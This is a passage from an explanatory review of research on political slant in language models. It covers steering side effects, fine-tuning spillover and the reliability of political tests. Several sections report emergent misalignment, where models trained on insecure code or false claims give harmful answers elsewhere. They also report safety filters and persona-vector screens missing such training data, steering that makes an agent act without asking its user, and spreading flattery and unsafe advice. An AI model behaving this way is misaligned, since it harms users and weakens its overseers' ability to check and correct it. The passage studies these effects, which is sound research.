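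Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast the effects from text the model had written without steering. They used it to learn a linear map $W$, which predicts activations a few layers after the steered layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. Their forecast for how steering along $v_i$ affects behaviour $j$ is $(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$. This formula treats the steered and affected behaviours differently, so it can predict that steering towards behaviour $i$ increases $j$ while steering towards $j$ decreases $i$.

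For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The overlap shortcut, applied in the same way, got 66% to 75% right, and the differences were within the margin of error. The 10% that the forecast flagged included only about a fifth of the effects that turned out to be largest, so a developer who audited only the flagged behaviours would have missed most of the big changes.

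The forecast was worse at predicting the size of an effect. Its ranking of the side effects by size had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, even after the researchers left out behaviours that their probes couldn't detect well. Knowing which behaviours move easily, whatever the target, predicted the largest effects better. The measurements also have a weakness, because a human rater scored 15 of the behaviours and met the preset standard for agreement with the scoring model on only four. The 67 behaviours don't include political slant.

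### Five traits that moved together

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) tried to control five traits of an AI agent separately. He used a Qwen model with 35 billion weights and gave it 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The table shows how far steering along each direction at a strength of 2 moved three of his measures, in standard deviations.

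| Direction | Its own trait | Autonomy | Tool use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

No direction had its largest effect on the trait it was aimed at, and steering the model towards deference made it less deferential. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly change the same tendency, which is to act independently instead of asking the user. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so if he is right, steering in quite different directions leads to the same behaviour.

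Part of this result probably comes from the scoring. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, so a model that did nothing would also count. Yap reports that the persistence and risk-taking directions mostly stopped the model from asking questions without getting it to do anything else, so their autonomy scores of 1.29 may largely reflect inactivity. The other three directions did increase tool use, but in different ways. The autonomy direction raised the share of tool calls that ran code from zero to 48%, while with the tool-use direction, applied at a higher strength, 88% of tool calls were web searches. The evidence for a shared tendency therefore comes from three directions in one model, and their effects differ somewhat.

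Similarly, a developer with separate controls for abortion, immigration and taxes might find that all three mostly move the model left or right, as Claude's pro-life component partly did.

### Cancelling a side effect with another control

Coupled controls can still be useful if a developer knows the couplings. Suppose that turning a slant control up by 1 moves a model's political slant by 1.0 and its rate of invented facts by 0.4, each on its own scale. Turning up an invention control by 1 moves slant by 0.3 and invented facts by 0.9. The developer wants to change slant by 1 and leave invented facts alone, so the settings $x$ and $y$ must satisfy

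$$x+0.3y=1,\qquad 0.4x+0.9y=0.$$

The second equation gives $y=-0.44x$, and substituting this into the first gives $x\approx1.15$ and $y\approx-0.51$. Turning down the invention control removes the invented facts that the slant control adds.

The calculation assumes that turning a control down has exactly the opposite effect of turning it up. But if a model already rarely invents facts, turning the invention control down can't remove many. If turning it down by 1 removes only 0.3, the same settings leave invented facts 0.31 higher, not far below the 0.4 the developer wanted to remove. Settings of 1.67 and −2.22 would cancel the increase in theory, but they require much stronger steering.

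The developer may also not have measured every trait that the controls affect. For example, the slant control could raise flattery by 0.2 and the invention control could lower it by 0.6, with neither effect measured.

| Settings | Slant | Invented facts | Flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slant control alone, at 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Slant 1.15, invention −0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |
| The same, if turning invention down works a third as well | 1 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

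Correcting the side effect the developer knew about has more than doubled flattery, which nobody measured. A third control could correct the flattery, but only if someone thought to test for it, and that control would have its own side effects.

Controls that do nearly the same thing are also hard to combine. If the invention control moved slant by 0.8 and invented facts by 0.4, the developer would need settings of 5 and −5, and the two strong pushes would mostly cancel each other. The shared pattern that Ong and colleagues found suggests that many real controls overlap in this way.

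A straight line approximates the effects of weak steering reasonably well. Ong and colleagues detected curvature in 12% to 23% of their tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was slight. But they tested only strengths at which the text stayed coherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B over a wider range. The intended trait typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while the answers became steadily less coherent and less relevant to the question.

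A curve can also change direction more than once. At a strength of 2, the model steered with Yap's tool-use direction made no tool calls in 58% of tasks, compared with 38% before steering. At a strength of 3, the model made three times as many calls as it did without steering. A developer who stopped at 2 might have concluded that the direction made the model less likely to use tools.

### One control, several or none

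The evidence is against a single control that changes only political slant, and better fits several coupled controls. These controls' effects are far larger than those of random directions, Ong and colleagues got similar tables from separate halves of their prompts, and weak steering has roughly linear effects. So a developer who measures the couplings can correct for some of them.

These measurements apply only to the model, method and range of strengths that produced them, and only to the behaviours that someone chose to score. Gemma and Llama shifted in opposite political directions, which shows that an effect found in one model can be reversed in another. Forecasts can't yet replace measurements because they miss most of the largest effects. A developer who wants to steer a model's politics would have to measure the side effects on the version that will be released, with the prompts its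 users are likely to send, and measure them again after any retraining.

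## Does retraining on one topic change opinions on others?

Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can spill over into others, a side effect that Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had earlier shown that fine-tuning on openly political material changes a model's answers on political topics the material doesn't cover. Keeping partisan text out of the training data may not prevent this. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that a model's politics can shift even when the data is sober, defensible and about one subject. They call this ideological generalisation.

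### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues had a language model write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. For a question about the best tax base for raising revenue, the model wrote a right-leaning answer in favour of taxing consumption rather than capital, a left-leaning answer in favour of taxing capital gains and wealth, and a balanced answer weighing efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. The researchers checked that the answers stayed on economics, then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

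They then asked each copy about ten other subjects. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a question $p$ and a subject $k$, the shift is

$$\Delta_k(p)=T_k(p)-B_k(p),$$

where $T_k(p)$ is the fine-tuned copy's average score over several answers to the question, and $B_k(p)$ is the same average for GPT-4.1 before this fine-tuning. A negative shift is a move to the right. The breadth of the generalisation is the range of subjects on which the average shift is reliably different from zero.

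| Subject | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Balanced data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |

All thirty shifts (three copies, ten subjects) were statistically significant. On new economics questions, the right-leaning data moved the model by −0.23 and the left-leaning data by +0.26, so opinions on other subjects moved almost as far as those on the training subject. Answers to everyday questions about holidays and food also became slanted. Answers barely changed on a control set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

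The judge was GPT-4.1 itself, which may have political leanings that affect its scores. Graham and colleagues therefore rewrote 159 questions as a choice between a right-coded and a left-coded option and counted how often the models picked each. The copy trained on right-leaning data chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, and the copy trained on left-leaning data chose it 84% of the time. Graham and colleagues also used survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. Before retraining, GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047 on a similarity scale. Training on right-leaning economics reduced that gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics widened it to 0.072.

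The researchers asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", and a judge labelled 28% of the right-tuned copy's answers extreme, compared with none of the original model's.

Training data that a company might use had similar effects. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who stresses diversity and inclusion, moved the model left by 0.15. Sixty-two slanted answers about portfolios, revenue forecasts and pricing had about three quarters as much effect as the academic economics answers.

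GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason before answering. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, the shifts went the same way but were smaller, at −0.04 and +0.09. The researchers trained only one copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset, so their error margins reflect variation between questions, not between training runs. This matters little for the large, matched shifts to left and right, but more for the small shifts.

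### Balanced data moved the model too

Training on the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten subjects, about a quarter as far as training on the right-leaning answers did. In Gemma, the balanced answers moved the judge's scores further right (−0.060) than the right-leaning answers did (−0.039), but the right-leaning answers had the larger effect when Gemma had to choose between two options.

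Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still implies right-leaning views relative to GPT-4.1's defaults. Another possibility is that the model learned to be balanced. Both models started slightly left of the middle of the scale, so any move towards the middle was a move to the right. On economics, GPT-4.1's average score went from 0.54 to 0.50, the midpoint, and Gemma's average over the other subjects went from 0.58 to 0.52.

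The balanced copy also scored as more extreme on prompts designed to draw out extreme views, which fits this second reading. On a scale where 1 is fully extreme, its score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts meant to draw out hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.22 on those meant to draw out hard-left views. A model that has learned to weigh both sides in an academic voice may do so even with claims that the original model would have dismissed. The balanced copy gave no extreme answers to the eight open questions.

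Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by training a right-leaning model on the same balanced answers. If it moved left, the answers would be making it more balanced, and if it moved further right, they would be slanted. Developers face the same practical problem either way, because even-handed training material on one subject can change a model's political opinions on others.

### Showing examples compared with training on them

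GPT-4.1 might already associate free-market economics with conservative views on crime, in which case a few examples in the prompt should be enough to bring those views out. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. This is called few-shot prompting. The researchers define amplification as the extra shift that comes from fine-tuning:

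$$A_k=\Delta_k^{\text{tuned}}-\Delta_k^{\text{prompted}},$$

where the two terms are the average shifts of the fine-tuned copy and of the prompted model over the questions on subject $k$.

With left-leaning examples, prompting moved answers on the ten other subjects by 0.15 on average, and fine-tuning by about 0.2. With right-leaning examples, prompting moved them by only 0.01, and fine-tuning again by about 0.2. The right-leaning prompt still produced nearly the whole shift on economics. But on crime it moved answers 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right, so $A_k$ was −0.42.

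Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will push a model. Their results support this for left-leaning data. With the right-leaning data, a developer using this method would have expected almost no spread to other topics, and the wrong direction on crime. They suggest that the gap between prompting and fine-tuning is largest where safety training would normally suppress the output. Some of the gap may also arise because the five examples in the prompt contain less information than the 200 used for fine-tuning.

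In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos also found that fine-tuning did more than prompting. They trained three open models to take five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, and explicit instructions to adopt a position added little to the effect of the training. Their data came from politicians' statements on 65 topics, so the experiment didn't test whether training on one topic changes opinions on others.

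### From insecure code to a different character

In the best-known case of narrow training with broad effects, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, scoring behaviour on a 100-point scale where higher is better. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42 after training on insecure code but scored 94 after training on secure code. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 fell from 89 to 54 with insecure code and to 84 with secure code.

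Retraining on harmless data can also affect other topics. Graham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Betley's group trained models on outdated bird taxonomy, and the models seemed to adopt a different identity on other subjects as well.

A common explanation is that training favours a general character that fits the examples over a rule limited to the topic. Pre-training has exposed the network to text by many kinds of people, including free-market conservatives. Writing more like a free-market conservative makes all 200 right-leaning economics answers more likely at once. A rule such as "be conservative about economics and nothing else" would fit the examples equally well, because none of them is about crime, but the network may not already have a way to represent that rule.

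Suppose the conservative slant of a model's answers is $2g+e$ on economics and $2g$ on everything else. Here $g$ is the strength of a general conservative character, $e$ is a slant confined to economics, and the factor of 2 reflects the character's strong existing connections to the output. Both $g$ and $e$ start at 0, and training needs to raise the slant on economics to 1. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on the output, so $g$ grows twice as fast as $e$. Training ends with $g=0.4$ and $e=0.2$, which gives a slant of 1 on economics and 0.8 on everything else. Changing only the economics slant, with $g=0$ and $e=1$, would fit the training examples just as well, but it requires a larger total change to the weights.

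Real networks have billions of weights and no variable that corresponds neatly to $g$. Still, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that in emergent misalignment, the broad solution is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one, which supports the same idea.

### Rival explanations

Some of the evidence for the character explanation comes from a copy of GPT-4.1 that Graham and colleagues trained on 150 answers in the voice of a classical-music snob. Its answers moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but to the left on the environment (+0.08) and on politics outside the West (+0.10). If training had moved only one left–right setting, all three would have moved in the same direction. A snobbish professor might plausibly hold that mixture of views, though the researchers suggested the professor after seeing the results.

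Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They trained models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance that either displayed an evil character or were merely wrong. In both models they tried, the evil character spread to unrelated prompts and general knowledge stayed almost intact. Training on the wrong answers produced almost no misalignment but lowered knowledge scores. This shows that a character can spread easily once the training data displays one, but it is weaker evidence about dry economics answers, which at most imply one. Nadaf's experiment with persona directions also supports the character explanation.

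Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose in *Knowingly Wrong* that emergent misalignment instead comes from training a model to say things that contradict what it represents as true. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight Qwen model on incorrect answers at five levels of wrongness. After training on mildly wrong mathematics solutions, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong solutions. The tuned model wrote the wrong answers in free text but still gave the true ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

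This might help to explain why, in the economics experiment, the right-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 gave extreme answers to the eight open questions far more often than the left-tuned copy did (28% against 1%). If GPT-4.1's defaults lean left, right-leaning answers conflict with them more. But an opinion about taxes isn't false in the way a wrong sum is, and nobody measured what GPT-4.1 represented as true about economics. Most of the eight questions were also about ethnic groups, gender or sexuality, which give a hard-right model more scope for extreme answers than a hard-left one.

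Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. They call this persona-model collapse. They had models answer 30 moral questions while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to do some of this damage too. Something similar may have happened to the right-tuned copy of GPT-4.1, because it also became more extreme on prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, from 0.11 to 0.31, whereas a purely conservative character wouldn't have.

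Part of the spread may come from an association with the words "left" and "right" more than from a political outlook. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, the right-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 chose "right" a little more often than the original model did, and the left-tuned copies chose it less often. Their choices between east and west didn't change.

The character explanation best accounts for the direction of the shift, because it can explain why training on the same 200 questions moved GPT-4.1 left with one set of answers and right with another. Damaged characters and a conflict with the model's beliefs can't explain that, but they may help to explain how extreme some of the answers became.

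### Trying to contain the spread

As a remedy, Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary answers about programming, productivity and practical tasks. This cut the average shift on other subjects from +0.19 to +0.10 for left-leaning data and from −0.20 to −0.02 for right-leaning data. The left-tuned copy still shifted significantly on all ten subjects, but the right-tuned copy did so on only two. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning training lost more of its effect because it went against GPT-4.1's leftward defaults. Their tables don't show how much of the intended slant on economics survived the mixing, so the remedy may have weakened the slant overall instead of confining it to economics.

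Answers to programming questions also depend little on whether a model has become more conservative, so mixing them into the training would barely limit $g$ in the example with $g$ and $e$. Mixing in the original model's answers on crime, health and the environment would limit $g$ directly, because those answers are only likely if $g$ stays near 0. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) provides some support for this. In its experiments on four behaviours and two models, a behaviour learned under one system prompt spread less to other settings when the training also preserved the model's default behaviour. But a developer can only protect the subjects that someone thought to include. Zhang and colleagues froze general political neurons, which doesn't require a list of subjects, but most of the spillover remained.

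Changing the tone of the training answers reduced the shifts on some measures but not on others. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly style without changing their content, the judge's ratings showed smaller shifts.

| Measure | Academic, right | Chatbot, right | Academic, left | Chatbot, left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average shift, by the judge | −0.20 | −0.13 | +0.19 | +0.16 |
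| Extreme answers to open questions | 28% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Left-coded option chosen | 23% | 27% | 84% | 83% |
| Closer to Democrats than Republicans by | 0.008 | −0.002 | 0.072 | 0.073 |

The last two rows hardly differ between the tones. The chatbot tone seems to have made the slant less visible in the models' prose while leaving their choices about as partisan as before. A developer who only read sample answers could wrongly conclude that the slant was gone.

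Developers can also try to catch troublesome data before training on it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track character traits such as dishonesty. To screen a dataset, a developer runs its $N$ answers through the untuned model and compares the readings with those for a matched set of unobjectionable answers:

$$\text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-a_i^{*})\cdot w,$$

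where $a_i$ is the average activation on answer $i$, $a_i^{*}$ is the average on its matched answer, and $w$ is the persona vector. A high score is a warning that training may strengthen the trait. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Chen's group found that movement along a persona vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a case where the screening fails. They taught a model false versions of 12 recent news events in two ways, by instructing it to assert the falsehood or by describing a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The instructions caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Both kinds of false data got similar persona vector scores, higher than those for true versions of the same events. The scores therefore separated false data from true, but didn't show which false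 version would cause more misalignment. Text filters did no better. Meta's Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset, though it and a GPT-4o judge each flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

Neither study tried persona vectors on political data. A vector for partisanship would probably flag the slanted economics answers, but so would any human reader. The balanced answers would be harder to catch, because if the developer compared them with a neutral reference, they might pass and still shift the model's opinions. Comparing them with the model's own answers to the same questions would make more sense, since how far a change spreads to other topics depends on the model's original opinions.

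### How far developers can predict the spread

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in how unsafe advice and flattery spread. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights in many different ways. Then they compared how often each showed the behaviour in the training subject ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another subject ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates roughly followed

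$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6 for medical and do-it-yourself advice. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe DIY advice 31% of the time, and a model at 84% on medicine would reach about 54% on DIY.

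A single line fitted the results from all five models well for every pair of subjects shown in the main comparison. To test whether the line could predict results for a new model, the researchers fitted it to four models and applied it to the fifth. The line explained a median of 94% of the variation in the held-out model for flattery, but only 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 was far off the pattern for unsafe advice. When training on extreme sports spread to medicine, its slope was 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

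Common ways of restraining training, such as a lower LoRA rank, reduced the spread to other subjects mostly by making the model learn less. Training only three late layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice for the same amount of learning, once the model had learned the behaviour well. This made no difference for flattery, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

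In GPT-4.1, opinions on other subjects shifted nearly as much as opinions on economics, which resembles the pattern for flattery. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political slant, but if it behaves like flattery, restricting training to late layers won't stop it from spreading to other subjects.

The formula also needs a set of models already trained and tested on the same pair of subjects, and it uses the new model's behaviour after training. It can therefore save a developer some testing, but it can't predict a dataset's effects before training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers a rougher guide that can be used before training. Behaviour learned under a system prompt spreads less the further that prompt is from the model's default character. This only ranks training set-ups from narrower to broader and can't predict how far a behaviour will spread. *Predicting Alignment Generalization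 with Value Representations* (2026) examines when training on some values changes behaviour that expresses other values, which is the question closest to politics.

Developers can sometimes estimate how far a known behaviour will spread to a known subject. Nobody has shown that this works for political opinions, or for subjects the developers didn't think to measure.

### What deliberate political tuning costs

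Some developers want a model's opinions to shift across many topics, for instance so that it can draft partisan campaign material. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) examines what else changes in a partisan model besides its opinions. It tests seven models told to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. It also tests versions of two of them, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned with the social-media data from *PoliTune*.

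Fine-tuning changed the models' politics more effectively than role-play did, but it could damage their reasoning. On logic questions, Llama's score fell from 61% to 51% after left-wing tuning and hardly changed after right-wing tuning. Mistral's score fell from 51% to 45% after left-wing tuning and to 27% after right-wing tuning, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The right-wing Mistral also had the largest drop in truthfulness. But the left-wing tuned models did better on politically sensitive factual questions than models role-playing left-wing views.

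Role-play made the models less fair to opponents than fine-tuning did. Korver and colleagues gave each model short biographies of ordinary Americans, changing only the word "liberal" or "conservative", and compared how positively the model continued them. Mistral favoured liberals by 3.25 points when it played a left-winger and conservatives by 2.50 points when it played a right-winger. The versions fine-tuned to be left-wing and right-wing favoured their own side by only 1.25 and 0.50 points, respectively.

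The audit can't show that political tuning damages reasoning in general, because it covered only two fine-tuned models, both small and both trained on the same collection of posts. Korver and colleagues think the likely cause is the quality of the data, since nobody had checked the posts for accuracy. The economics experiment supports this explanation, because all the politically tuned copies of GPT-4.1 scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test. A developer who checked only the model's mathematics after fine-tuning would therefore have seen no sign that its views on crime had changed.

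## Do political tests measure a stable leaning?

Graham and colleagues scored GPT-4.1's views on crime in more than one way and reported that economics training shifted them. But when they made the training answers friendlier, the shift got smaller on one measure and hardly changed on another. Other researchers have the same problem, because two tests of the same model can indicate quite different political leanings.

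Some variation is inevitable, since a leaning is an average over particular questions in a particular setting. A test measures a stable leaning if the result stays about the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions, and if it predicts what the model writes in ordinary use.

### Five forms of test

| Form | What the model does | What the examiner assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
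| Questionnaire | Rates its agreement with fixed statements | The ratings match what the model would write elsewhere |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two options or candidates | The pick shows a preference and not just obedience |
| Open answers | Writes freely, and a person or another model scores the text | The scorer knows where the middle is |
| Paired prompts | Handles matching requests from opposite sides | The two requests really are equivalent |
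| Comparison with politicians | Writes text or votes on motions, as politicians do | Talking or voting like a party means sharing its views |

Questionnaires are popular because they are easy to run. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that all except Grok had changed little as politics in Washington shifted. But a questionnaire's result could change if its writers chose different statements. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. It includes every motion that went to a vote in a given period, so the researchers don't select the motions, though parties still decide which ones to put forward.

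Comparing vocabulary avoids asking the model for an opinion at all. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, collected 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use much more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants". He had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, then compared their use of these terms with each party's. The distance between two sets of frequencies $P$ and $Q$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

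$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i),$$

which is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose the only terms are "estate tax" and "death tax". Democrats use them in the ratio 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and a model 70 to 30. The model's distance is 0.01 from the Democrats and 0.19 from the Republicans, so it talks more like a Democrat.

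Rozado checked the method on a million news articles from 48 outlets, where partisan vocabulary correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of the outlets' slant. One weakness he points out is that Democratic terms such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English. That could explain why RightwingGPT, a model deliberately trained on right-wing data, used Republican terms only slightly more than Democratic ones.

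### Rewording the instructions

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues challenged the use of questionnaires. They used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", and gives an economic and a social score, each from −10 to 10. Models' answers changed when the researchers made them use the multiple-choice format, and changed again when the wording changed slightly or the models could answer freely. This account comes from *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), a study of which factors affect the scores.

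Kamal and colleagues gave the test to four open models with four to eight billion weights. They used ten wordings of the instruction from Röttger's study, and for each they tried eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its next word, including how random the choice is. To judge whether a factor mattered, they used analysis of variance, which is based on the ratio

$$F=\frac{\text{variation between groups}}{\text{variation within groups}} .$$

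If the wording made no difference, grouping the scores by wording would give an $F$ of around 1.

Only one of the generation settings had a significant effect, and only in one model. Wording mattered much more, with $F$ between 3.9 and 29 for the social score and between 4.9 and 21.5 for the economic one, in an analysis that combined the models with fine-tuned copies. Scores on a second questionnaire, 8 Values, were just as sensitive to wording. So the instability doesn't come mainly from randomness in the models' answers, and running the same prompt a hundred times won't remove it.

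An $F$ value shows that wording has an effect but doesn't give its size in points, so it doesn't distinguish a move from −4 to −3 from a move across the centre. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) comes closer to showing the difference. It samples 300 versions of the Political Compass Test for eight Gemma and Qwen models, varying the language, instructions, answer format, order of options and more. The instructions, language and format all changed the scores considerably, but when averaged over the versions, most of the models were on the libertarian left. For these models, the side seems more reliable than the exact position, and a score from one version of the test isn't very reliable.

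### Neutral training data moved the scores too

Kamal and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on eight datasets. Each of four kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, had one politically neutral dataset and one with strong political content. Together, the fine-tuned models and the untuned originals completed 2,693 tests.

Training on neutral data changed the scores about as often as training on political data did. The researchers found significant shifts from the original models in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text, and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. They note that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and conclude that the test may not be a valid measure of bias in a model.

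Their statistics probably make the shifts look more certain than they are. Each copy took the test up to 80 times, but the eight generation settings barely changed the answers, so many of the results are near-duplicates. They also expected that fine-tuning a small number of weights wouldn't change a model's politics, although *PoliTune* had already shown that LoRA can move a model left or right. Their finding about neutral data is stronger, because repeating the training on one dataset with different random starting points didn't change the results significantly. Luck in a single training run is therefore an unlikely explanation for that dataset's results.

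This does not necessarily contradict the economics experiment, in which left-leaning and right-leaning answers to the same questions pushed GPT-4.1 in opposite directions, because the two studies measured different things. Kamal and colleagues classified datasets by whether the text was political, regardless of which side it favoured, and then counted shifts in either direction. Any fine-tuning might move a model's score by, say, 0.8, perhaps because the model becomes more willing to agree with statements, while one-sided data adds a further shift of 1.

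| Training data | Shift from any training | Shift from the slant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Left-leaning | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Right-leaning | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |

A researcher who only counted shifts would conclude that neutral text has more effect than left-leaning text. Subtracting the left-leaning copy's score from the right-leaning copy's removes the 0.8 shift they share and leaves a gap of 2, all due to the slant. Graham and colleagues could make that comparison because their datasets matched.

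A growing tendency to agree could plausibly explain the shared shift. Bhatia and colleagues found that tuning on Alpaca made a small Llama model more supportive of whatever was under discussion. Such a model would agree with more of the questionnaire's statements, which would move its score unless the statements were evenly balanced.

Questionnaires can still detect a strong slant. Rozado gave three of them to RightwingGPT and LeftwingGPT, and both models scored on the intended side. But a change in score after retraining is weak evidence of a change in political opinion unless the researcher also trained a copy of the model on neutral data or on the opposite slant.

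### Thirty words per answer

Open questions avoid the multiple-choice format. Schaul (2026) put political questions to six models in June for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The questions came from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and the published percentages are consistent with 30 questions in total. The Post reached the models through their APIs and told them to answer in at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade level and not in the first person. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

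Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the split for all six, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* names the versions. In the last column, a left-only answer counts as −1, a right-only answer as 1, and an answer with both as 0.

| Model | Only left | Only right | Both | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
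| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | −0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | −0.63 |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | −0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | −0.07 |

(Mediaite lists Grok's three figures without labels, and the table assumes the same order as for the other models.)

Arya's result is striking because Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the model as built on conservative principles. But the differences among Arya, Claude and Grok in the first column are too small to mean much, because a share of 43% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points.

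The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable. An OpenAI model sorted the answers for that check, and it agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the same prompt gives the same overall result, but not that other prompts would, and much of the criticism has been about the Post's prompt. Anthropic's spokesperson said that Claude usually has more room for context when it discusses politics. Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and OpenAI could not reproduce the findings.

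The word limit makes it hard to tell what users see, because a model that would normally write a paragraph for each side has to leave something out. The instructions also call the answer an essay, and essays often argue for one position. The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers used the same prompt but asked for longer answers.

The best defence of the test is that Gemini had the same 30-word limit and still included both sides 93% of the time. Lack of space also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning position about 24 times and only the right-leaning one once. The test therefore gives some information about which arguments a model puts first when it can't include them all, which matters wherever people read short AI summaries. But the 80% figure isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT's users get a one-sided answer.

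The choice of questions may explain part of the leftward lean. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Rejecting conquest counts as left-leaning, although many conservatives would reject it too. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. The choice of questions doesn't explain the whole lean, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. The Post could have settled much of the argument by repeating the test with a looser word limit and without the fringe questions.

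### Nearly 500 elections

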